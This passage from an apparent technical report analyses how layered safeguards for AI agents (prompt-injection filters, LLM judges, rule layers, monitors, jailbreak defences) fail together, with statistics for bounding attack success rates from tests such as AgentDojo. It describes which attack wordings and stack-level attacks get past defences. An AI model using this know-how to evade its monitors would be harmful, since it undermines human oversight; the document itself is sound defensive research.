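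The error from assuming independence also grows with the number of components. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on about 0.02% of inputs. Taking a majority vote of five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

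Taking a majority vote among several classifiers also increases the error rate on any input that more than half of them get wrong. With the email figures above, one classifier misses 10% of injections, a majority of three misses 8.1%, and a majority of five misses 8.4%. As more classifiers are added, the miss rate rises back toward 10%, because the vote catches nearly all the easy emails but misses nearly all the hard ones. A system that blocks an email when any one classifier flags it avoids this problem, but it blocks more legitimate emails.

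Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average over many possible pairs of components. A particular pair may do better, and two programs could even fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone can estimate θ for a new software project, since that would require many separately written versions of the program. Estimating θ is easier for AI safeguards, because a tester can run many existing models on the same injected email and count how many miss it. But those models are not a random sample, and many were trained on similar data.

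### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

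The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, these rates would lead us to expect about 127 inputs on which two or more programs fail. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the common faults that an early analysis identified involved programs from both universities. But the effects of a shared mistake varied widely. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but there were only eight inputs on which it made more than one program fail.

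Another mistake was to check for only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, that show three points lie on a straight line. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Counting only these failures, φ is 0.40, the maximum for rates this unequal. So even when an analyst knows that two safeguards have the same flaw, they still have to compare the safeguards' records to find out how often both fail together.

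Redundancy can still help despite these results. Littlewood and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, systems that took a majority vote of three programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of those three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average benefit of a second or third safeguard is a poor guide to its benefit in a particular agent.

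The experiment used fairly small programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. But the experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures.

### When different designs help

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every component from the same population, so an input is equally hard for all of them on average. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to components that developers build with deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of hard and easy inputs. For methods A and B,

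joint failure rate = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, which makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

Suppose again that each safeguard misses 70% of the emails in its own hard 10% and 3.3% of the rest. If the same emails are hard for both, the safeguards jointly miss 5% of all emails. If the two hard groups don't overlap, they jointly miss 0.56%, less than the 1% expected if they failed independently. The joint miss rate can therefore rise much further above 1% than it can fall below it.

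Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applied the same mathematics to hardware and expected negative covariance to be very rare in practice. But using different designs can help even when the covariance is positive. In a worked example with hypothetical data, two components of type A fail together 9.1% of the time, two of type B 7.6%, and one of each 6.6%. The mixed pair's rate is the lowest, but it is still more than twice the 2.9% obtained by multiplying the two components' individual failure rates.

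Littlewood also shows that if a designer knows two types of component differ but has no reason to prefer a pair of one type to a pair of the other, a mixed pair is the better choice on average. When one type is clearly more reliable, the designer has to weigh its lower failure rate against the greater overlap in failures between two components of the same type.

For an email assistant, this supports combining a filter model that reads text with a monitor that checks recipients. Clever wording can make an injection hard for the filter to detect, but it doesn't affect whether the recipient is on an approved list. A second language model from another company also differs in design, but it has to judge the same wording.

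### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess machinery often use a simpler method. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components through one shared cause, such as the same maintenance error on two pumps. The beta-factor model divides the failure probability p of each component into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable the whole group, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect one component at a time. For two components,

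joint failure probability ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a reliability software manual, describes a version that ignores the second term, the chance that separate causes disable both components. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* explains how to add common causes to a fault tree. The analyst replaces each component's basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the component's individual failure and the common-cause failure. Because the common-cause failure is an input to both OR gates, it alone can satisfy an AND gate that combines them.

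Even a moderate β means that each component must be much more reliable to meet the same target. Littlewood cites hardware data with β values between 0.07 and 0.4. He discusses a system that needs two of its three components to work and has a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands, but with realistic common causes, each could fail only about five times.

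#### Fitting β to failure records

An analyst can fit β by working out what share of component failures happened in common-cause events. For two similar components, if exactly one failed on n₁ occasions and both failed on n₂, the simplest estimate is

β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂).

In the earlier example, the safeguards missed 49 emails together and each missed another 51 alone, so β is 98/200, or 0.49.

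This estimate treats every coincidence as a common-cause failure. That is reasonable for pumps that fail once in 1,000 demands, because chance coincidences are very rare, but safeguards against prompt injection can fail much more often. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of emails would both miss about 10 emails in 1,000 by chance, and the formula would give a β of 0.1 even though they have no common cause. The full equation for the joint failure probability allows for chance coincidences, and using it lowers the β estimate for the 49 joint misses from 0.49 to 0.46. That is close to the φ of 0.43, as expected when the miss rates are equal and fairly low.

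#### What a single β hides

The beta-factor model assumes that the components are alike. If one safeguard misses 2% of emails and the other 20%, it isn't clear which rate β should multiply. Multiplying the weaker safeguard's rate by a β of 0.46 gives a joint miss rate of at least 9%, which is impossible because the stronger one misses only 2%.

Holding β constant can also make improvements look more effective than they are. Littlewood points out that work that makes each component more reliable may leave the common causes in place. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of emails, of which 4.6 percentage points come from a common cause. If their developers reduce only the other misses, bringing each filter's miss rate down to 6%, an analyst who keeps β at 0.46 will estimate that the filters jointly miss about 2.9%. The true figure is still at least 4.6%, and β has risen to 0.77.

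For larger groups, the model assumes that a common cause disables every component, never just some of them. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never all failed together, but two failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343 and four on 242. Engineers have more detailed models for such cases. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe one of these, the alpha-factor model, as among the most widely adopted. It has separate parameters for the share of failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on.

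The analyst must also decide which components belong in a group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says these groups usually contain components that are similar in ways such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An analyst who followed that practice might group two filters from one company and leave out a quarantined model from another company. The calculation would then omit cases where a hard email causes dissimilar safeguards to fail together.

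### The email tree with dependent failures

In the email assistant's fault tree, the quarantined model obeys 10% of injections and the filter misses 10%, so under independence both fail on 1% of injected emails. Yang found a median φ of 0.43 between pairs of language models that judged agents' actions. If the same value held between the quarantined model and the filter, which nobody has established, both would fail on 4.87%:

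0.10 × 0.10 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487.

The base tree's assumption that the planner follows 20% of the injections it reads also needs correcting, because those injections have already got past two safeguards and are probably more persuasive than average. In the example with hard and easy emails, a third safeguard that misses 10% of all injections misses 69% of those that got past the first two. A figure of 60% for the planner is therefore plausible, but still a guess.

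The monitor still admits 5% of the resulting calls, so the text route's probability becomes 0.0487 × 0.60 × 0.05, or about 0.0015. The table shows how the total for the whole tree changes while the typed route stays at 0.001 and the bypass route at 0.000005.

| Assumptions | Text route | Total | Text route's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0, planner follows 20% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9% |
| φ = 0.43, planner follows 20% | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 33% |
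| φ = 0.43, planner follows 60% | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 59% |
| φ = 1, planner follows 100% | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 83% |

The total in the third row is a little over twice the original estimate, a difference well within the order-of-magnitude accuracy that analysts expect of a fault tree. However, the ranking of the routes has reversed. With φ at 0.43, the text route contributes more to the total than the typed route if the planner follows more than about 41% of the injections that reach it.

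This changes which repair helps most. In the original tree, halving the rate of wrong choices on the typed route lowered the total by 45%, and halving the rate at which the monitor admits harmful calls lowered it by 5%. With the figures in the third row, the first repair lowers the total by 20% and the second by 30%. A developer who assumed independence would have worked on the list of choices, but tightening the monitor would lower the total more.

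Dependence also makes it harder to predict how much a better quarantined model would help. Suppose retraining cuts the share of injections that the model obeys from 10% to 5%. If the injections it no longer obeys are all ones that the filter would have caught anyway, the joint failure rate stays at 4.87% and the total doesn't fall. If they are ones that the filter misses, the text route almost disappears and the total drops to about 0.0010. The model's own failure rate is 5% in both cases, so a tester has to run the retrained model and the filter on the same attacks to distinguish the two cases.

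The recalculation doesn't change the typed route's risk, but the two figures behind that risk may also be dependent, because an attacker would aim for wrong choices that lead to a harmful action, such as releasing a payment. If 15% of wrong choices led to a harmful action instead of 5%, the typed route's risk would rise to 0.003 and again be the larger of the two routes' risks.

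## How strongly do real safeguards fail together?

An analyst's trust in the φ of 0.43 borrowed for the email assistant's tree should depend on what the underlying tests measured. Yang tested a set of rules and several model judges on the same agent actions. The judges tended to miss the same actions as one another, but the rules mostly missed different ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences against jailbreaks and found that much of a measured correlation can come from the attack rather than the safeguards.

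### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Each of Yang's five safeguards reads an action that an agent proposes, such as a shell command, and can allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns. The four judges are general-purpose chat models: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). All five safeguards received the same 1,119 labelled actions and should have blocked 560 of them. No attacker adapted the actions to get past the safeguards.

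The table shows the misses among those 560 actions, with referrals to a human counted as catches.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 7.7% | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.94 |
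| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |

Haiku and Opus both miss almost five times as many actions as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. The rules and Opus both miss seven actions, very close to the prediction, although the rules alone are less accurate than either Haiku or Opus.

The last column is a measure that Yang calls multiplication-equivalent layers. If n independent safeguards each missed a share g of the actions, all of them together would miss gⁿ. Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the real safeguards' miss rates and solves for the n that gives the observed joint miss rate P:

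n = ln P / ln g.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, including 29 that both missed. So g is 59/560, P is 29/560, and n is 2.96/2.25, or 1.32. Together, the two judges are about as effective as one and a third independent ones. For a pair, an n above 2 means that the misses overlap less than they would by chance.

The lowest possible value of n is 1 only when the safeguards have equal miss rates. For safeguards that miss 2% and 20%, complete overlap gives an n of 1.42. That could be misread as nearly half an extra layer, although the weaker safeguard adds no protection. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to every n. For the pairs in the table, it is at most 1.12.

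Yang also counted how many missed dangerous actions a further safeguard catches. Any three of the four judges together let through 19 to 32 of the dangerous actions, if referrals count as misses. The fourth judge caught 0 to 13 of these, about 6 on average. The rule layer caught 17 to 28, about 22 on average.

A safeguard's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to the other safeguards. Adding patterns for cloud services to the rule layer lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new patterns caught nothing that three judges had let through. Using a judge from a different company didn't help much either. Pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

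### Referrals, model versions and unfamiliar data

The table omits GPT-5.5 because its results depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch or a miss. It referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other safeguard. Counting referrals as misses instead of catches raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8% and its joint misses with Haiku from 6 to 31. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better each time.

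Whether a referral should count as a catch or a miss depends on what happens next. If somebody examines each referred action carefully, counting the referral as a catch is fair. If an email assistant's user approves every request without reading it, counting referrals as misses is closer to the truth. The φ of 0.43 is the median for pairs of judges when referrals count as misses, and individual pairs range from 0.33 to 0.60. When referrals count as catches, the median falls to 0.34.

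The service also did not always run the model Yang had requested, Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the change was the model name in the log. The substitution affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the judge's performance across collections would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from the majority version, but dropped the plan because it would have left only half the dangerous actions.

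Model versions can differ a lot in how many dangerous actions they miss. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. The same recorded version of Opus missed 48 in one run and 72 in another that presented the tasks differently. The overlap between safeguards' misses was more consistent. When Yang repeated the work with fixed versions, two judges' misses still overlapped heavily, while those of a rule layer and a judge did not.

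But the result for rules and judges is weaker than the table suggests. Before rerunning the judges, Yang set a test for independence based on the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one they caught. Independence gives an odds ratio of 1. Yang required the interval to fall between 0.5 and 2, and no pair passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% interval runs from 0.31 to 10. The data show no detectable correlation, but there could still be one large enough to matter.

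The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions, because one of the three collections had been used to tune them and the project team had patched gaps that a second exposed. On these two collections, the rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions. On the third, which mostly concerns cloud services that the default rules don't cover, it missed 46 of 87, or 53%. Even if two safeguards fail independently, one with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other misses.

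Yang then used another team's set of risky shell scripts, called RedCode-Exec. With referrals counted as misses, the rules missed 77% of the 558 scripts that all three judges had assessed, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. Yang placed each pair of safeguards on a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence. Pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43–0.49, compared with 0.86–1.10 on the project's own data. They were still more independent than pairs of judges, which scored 0.11–0.19. Most of the overlap between rules and judges arose because the same scripts were hard for both, despite their different designs.

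### Seven jailbreak safeguards attacked separately and together

Yang's safeguards all saw the same fixed texts. When an attacker can write a new text for each safeguard, there is more than one way to ask whether two of them fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

- **Same behaviour.** The attacker prepares a separate attack on each safeguard for the same harmful request. The tester records which requests get past each one.
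- **Same input.** Both safeguards receive the identical text, as the formula with φ requires.
- **Whole stack attacked.** The attacker targets the assembled system, which is what a deployed system faces.

None of these measures can replace another. For example, two safeguards might each fail on every request when facing an attack written for that safeguard, but each stop the attack written for the other. Their joint failure rate would then be high by the first measure and zero by the second.

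The experiment used 100 harmful requests and two open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The seven safeguards were a filter for improbable text, a detector of unusual tokens, a separate guard model, two probes that read the protected model's internal state, a cautionary system prompt, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the request. Most results below are for Vicuna, because attacks on it succeed often enough to measure.

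#### The correlation with no safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, starting from different random seeds. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so independent runs tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

Two runs against an undefended model had a same-behaviour correlation of 0.62, so a pair of safeguards has to exceed that level before a tester can attribute the correlation to the safeguards. Excluding the guard model, which stopped nearly everything, there were six safeguards. They form 15 pairs, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. But the three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide, so no pair could be distinguished from two runs against an undefended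 model.

The safeguards still failed together, so an estimate of joint risk for these requests has to include the correlation. The comparison shows only that the correlation may come from the requests and the attack, in which case it would change with them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17, but on Llama-2 the same adjustment removed only about a third of the correlation. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on which safeguards measure difficulty and how referrals are counted. These results vary too much for an analyst to apply one fixed allowance for difficulty to other agents.

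#### Safeguards that do nothing look perfectly correlated

For the same-input test, every safeguard received all 800 texts that the attacks had produced. The filter for improbable text and one of the probes blocked none of them, so their φ of exactly 1 doesn't suggest a serious shared weakness, as it normally would. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 texts, and the guard model blocked 786.

A tester can detect this problem by also running the 800 texts against the unprotected model. If a safeguard's results match the unprotected model's, its correlation with other safeguards is not evidence of how its design relates to theirs.

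#### Predictions from separate tests were too low

The last column below gives the share of requests that succeeded when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack. The prediction is the share of requests on which every safeguard in the stack had failed when tested separately.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter and token detector | 72% | 65% | 72% |
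| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token detector and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together did better than the best single one, but by less than predicted. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have given about 14%, a quarter of the true figure.

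Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards. For the first three pairs, chance variation between attack runs may be enough to explain it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the unprotected model. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two separate runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests even with no safeguard present, which is almost exactly what the separate tests predicted for those pairs. An attacker facing both safeguards together needs only one success, and succeeded on 72% to 76% of requests, about the same as with no defence. Combining the results of separate attack runs can therefore make useless safeguards appear to help.

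Interaction between the safeguards is clearer in the false alarms, because harmless requests involve no search for an attack. The unprotected model refused 8% of the 100 harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one of them. All seven together refused 83%, including 23 requests that none had refused alone.

The effectiveness of the best safeguard, the guard model, also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts by the first method and 19% by a second, although the second tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate texts. With the second method, the correlation between runs without safeguards was lower, at 0.30, and again no pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks and don't claim that their results extend to prompt injection.

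### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Safeguards built from language models may also fail together because the models make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

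After allowing for other characteristics, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers modestly more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared base architecture added a further 8 points on the second leaderboard. On a third task, rating how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of sharing a developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

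The models' accuracy could matter more than their developer. Kim and colleagues' regression for the first leaderboard implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. The difference is 5 points on the second leaderboard. Replacing both models in an agent with more accurate ones could therefore lower each model's miss rate but increase the overlap between the remaining misses.

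More recent evidence shows that some pairs of models still share fewer wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how much better a program compresses two models' answers together than separately. They then compared this measure with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. It stayed close to 0.14 regardless of how much the models' answers differed in meaning.

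So it may be possible to use ordinary text to choose a better pair of models before any attack. But even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a system safer. The abstract of *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives correlations of roughly 0.40 to 0.65 among five models from different companies on 500 everyday calculations.

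Kim and colleagues' 60% is the rate at which two models agree on questions that both got wrong. It isn't a joint miss rate, which would measure how often both are wrong. In a yes-or-no judgement, two wrong models always agree because there is only one wrong answer. The studies give reason to expect that models share weaknesses, but they don't provide a value of φ for the email tree.

### What carries over to a quarantined and a privileged model

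The quarantined and privileged models never judge the same text, so a φ measured between two judges of the same text doesn't apply to them. Estimating how often they fail together requires the rate of wrong handoffs and the rate at which the planner deviates after a wrong handoff.

With a typed handoff, the planner cannot detect the injection, so it matters little whether the two models come from the same developer. A different planner reduces this part of the risk only if it writes safer plans.

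Free text is different because the quarantined model can write instructions that the planner then follows. An injection that reaches the planner has already worked on one language model, and Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect it to work on a similar one. But the quarantined model may also have weakened the injection by rewording it. Yang's judges read the original action without any rewording, so 0.43 could be too high or too low for the quarantined model and the planner.

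Yang's results also may not transfer to the monitor. Yang's rule layer matches patterns in the text of an action, whereas a monitor like CaMeL's checks where a value came from and who may receive it. Neither relies on a language model's judgement, so a low correlation is plausible. But Yang says the study did not test type systems or permission checks. In a dual-LLM agent, the monitor also checks only calls that the plan has already made possible, and harmful calls of this kind may be harder to tell from legitimate ones than the shell commands in Yang's collections are.

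### The experiment that would supply the missing figure

Yang reviewed several designs that keep injected content away from an agent's actions, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found no measurement of how one control's errors relate to another's. Wang's test with a reading agent and a reporting agent comes close, but it tracked a code rather than whether the planner obeyed injected instructions, and the code reached the second agent in only 19 runs.

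A direct measurement would start with injected emails and a clean version of each. The tester would run the complete agent on both versions, with the clean run standing in for the reference agent, and log the handoff, the planner's next step and the monitor's decision. Three comparisons would then separate the possible causes of a joint failure:

1. **Real handoffs against the planner's general miss rate.** The tester measures how often the planner deviates after a wrong handoff, and compares this with how often it follows the same injections when it reads the emails directly. The difference shows the combined effect of selection and rewriting.
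2. **Original wording against plain wording.** The tester replaces each wrong handoff with a neutral sentence that makes the same false claim. If the planner now deviates less often, some of the attacker's wording had survived the first model.
3. **One model against two.** The tester repeats the runs with each of, say, four models in each role. The resulting 16 combinations include the same model twice, two models from one developer and models from different developers.

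The precision of the planner's estimated failure rate depends on the number of wrong handoffs, not the number of emails. If the quarantined model obeys 10% of injections, 2,000 injected emails will produce about 200 wrong handoffs. If the planner follows 60% of those, the 95% confidence interval would be about 53% to 67%, which rules out the 20% in the original email tree. Emails that share an attack goal, as in Wu and Lim's test, carry less information than unrelated ones, so the tester would need many different goals as well as many emails.

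Repeated runs are also necessary. On Llama-2, the correlation between Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs without safeguards was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.30, which eight pairs of safeguards exceeded, so the comparison was inconclusive. The logs would have to record which model version actually answered each call, since a substitution like the one in Yang's study could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between emails.

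Even then, the conditional rates would apply only to the injections in the test. To measure how well the pair stops an attack designed to get past both safeguards, the tester would have to run that attack on the agent with both in place.

### Whether to mix kinds of safeguard

The best evidence for mixing kinds of safeguards is Yang's finding that adding rules caught about four times as many of the remaining dangerous actions as adding another judge did. The finding held when Yang changed the versions of the judges, and it fits Littlewood's argument for combining components that fail in different ways. The evidence for using models from different developers is much weaker. The DeepSeek judge overlapped with the other judges about as much as they overlapped with one another, and the developer had only a modest effect in Kim and colleagues' data.

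Choosing safeguards with different designs does not reliably improve protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed's token detector worked differently from the other six safeguards but stopped almost nothing. A rule layer with a judge beat a pair of judges in all 12 comparisons in Yang's second collection, but in at most one comparison in the cloud collection.

If the email assistant's quarantined model and a language-model filter each fail on 10% of injections, and the correlation between their failures is φ = 0.43, the filter misses 48.7% of the injections that the model obeys. A rule-based filter whose misses are independent of the model's would do better as long as it missed fewer than 48.7% of injections overall.

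| Filter | Misses alone | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, φ of 0.43 | 10% | 4.9% |
| Rules on familiar attacks, independent | 6% | 0.6% |
| Rules on unfamiliar attacks, independent | 53% | 5.3% |

Yang measured the two miss rates for rules on familiar and unfamiliar collections of dangerous actions, so they only illustrate the range for a filter that reads emails. The rules would cut joint failures to about an eighth of the model's figure on familiar attacks, but would do slightly worse than the model on unfamiliar ones, even assuming full independence.

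A developer could run both filters, but the false alarms in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack show that developers also need to measure how much each added safeguard disrupts legitimate use once the safeguards are combined. For the email assistant, that means counting the legitimate emails that the complete agent fails to handle, including any that each filter would have passed on its own.

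## How can a very small failure rate be estimated from tests?

In the original fault tree for the email assistant, about 0.11% of injected emails cause a harmful deviation. If that figure were right, a tester who sent the assistant 629 unrelated injected emails would have an even chance of seeing no harmful deviation. A test with no observed failures is therefore compatible with a range of failure rates. The width of that range depends on how many attacks the tester tried, how similar they were, and whether the tester would have noticed a successful one.

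### What zero successes show

If each attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 629 trials the bound is 0.48%, or about 1 in 210. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is always close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials that a target requires:

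n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Bounding the rate below 0.01% takes 29,956 clean trials, or about 30,000.

The same formula gives the chance that a test misses a real problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this false certification. If a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding no harmful answers. Reducing that chance below 5% takes at least 2,995 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100.

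The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation to any number of successes. For x successes in n trials, its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would have a 2.5% chance. One success in 629 trials gives an interval from 0.004% to 0.88%. No successes in 629 trials gives an interval from zero to 0.58%. That upper limit is higher than 0.48% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

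Published bounds also differ because researchers use different formulas. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and an upper bound of 1.58%. That figure comes from the Wilson interval, an approximation. The one-sided formula above gives 1.24% for the same result.

An analyst can also choose a threshold and calculate the confidence that the failure rate is below it when no attack succeeds in testing. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (Li, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behavior. If no attack succeeds in n runs, the confidence that the rate is below F is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, so 629 runs without a success give only 47% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Li and colleagues assume that the runs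 are independent, that the attack is known, and that the attacker keeps to one strategy. The last assumption fails if the attacker changes strategy in response to the defense.

#### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about p before the test. The prior is usually a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). After x successes in n trials, the updated distribution is also a beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x.

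| Prior | Mean after 629 clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 (every rate equally likely) | 0.16% | 0.47% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 (more weight on rates near 0% and 100%) | 0.08% | 0.30% |

The choice of prior changes the mean by a factor of two, because a test with no failures gives little information about how far below the bound the rate lies. The mean is still useful in a fault tree, because entering the observed rate of zero for one safeguard would remove its whole route from the total.

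### AgentDojo as a test set

The figure of 629 comes from the original version of *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals for each of four simulated workplaces. Every task is paired with every goal in the same workplace.

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
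| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

*SecOPD* (2026) reports that a later version has 949 cases because the office suite grew to 560. Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attempts per model, which matches that count.

In each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a web page. Code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as the grader because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model grader.

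The bound of 0.48% is too optimistic because the 629 cases share so many elements. It would be correct if success depended on every detail of a case. If success depended only on the attacker's goal, the cases would contain just 27 independent trials, and finding no successful attacks would be consistent with a success rate of up to 10.5%. The correct bound lies between these two, but the intervals that Debenedetti and colleagues report match the usual formula for 629 independent trials.

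Most tests also use a single wording for all the attacks. On GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 57.7% of cases when the message claimed to be an important note from the user, but in only 3.7% when the same goals followed the word "TODO". A test in which no attacks succeed with one wording is therefore weak evidence about another. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a defence that stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but let through 8.2% of attacks that a program generated.

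Some published results do not show this uncertainty. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists the attack success rate for three defences on AgentDojo as "0.00 ± 0.00". A common approximation for the margin of error multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so it gives zero whenever no attack succeeds. Even with no successes in 949 independent trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.32%.

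Running more trials is fairly cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 cases with GPT-4o would cost about $35, and at that rate 30,000 trials would cost under $1,700. Finding 30,000 attacks that differ enough to count as separate trials is much harder.

### Paraphrases add little evidence

Suppose a tester writes 100 attacks, has a language model paraphrase each one in 30 ways, and sees no successes in the 3,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.10%. But an agent that resists one version of an attack will probably resist most of the others.

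The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between attacks rather than between paraphrases of one attack. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for groups of equal size B:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

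Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3 and each attack has 30 paraphrases, the design effect is 9.7, so the 3,000 trials are as informative as about 309 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 0.10% to 0.96%.

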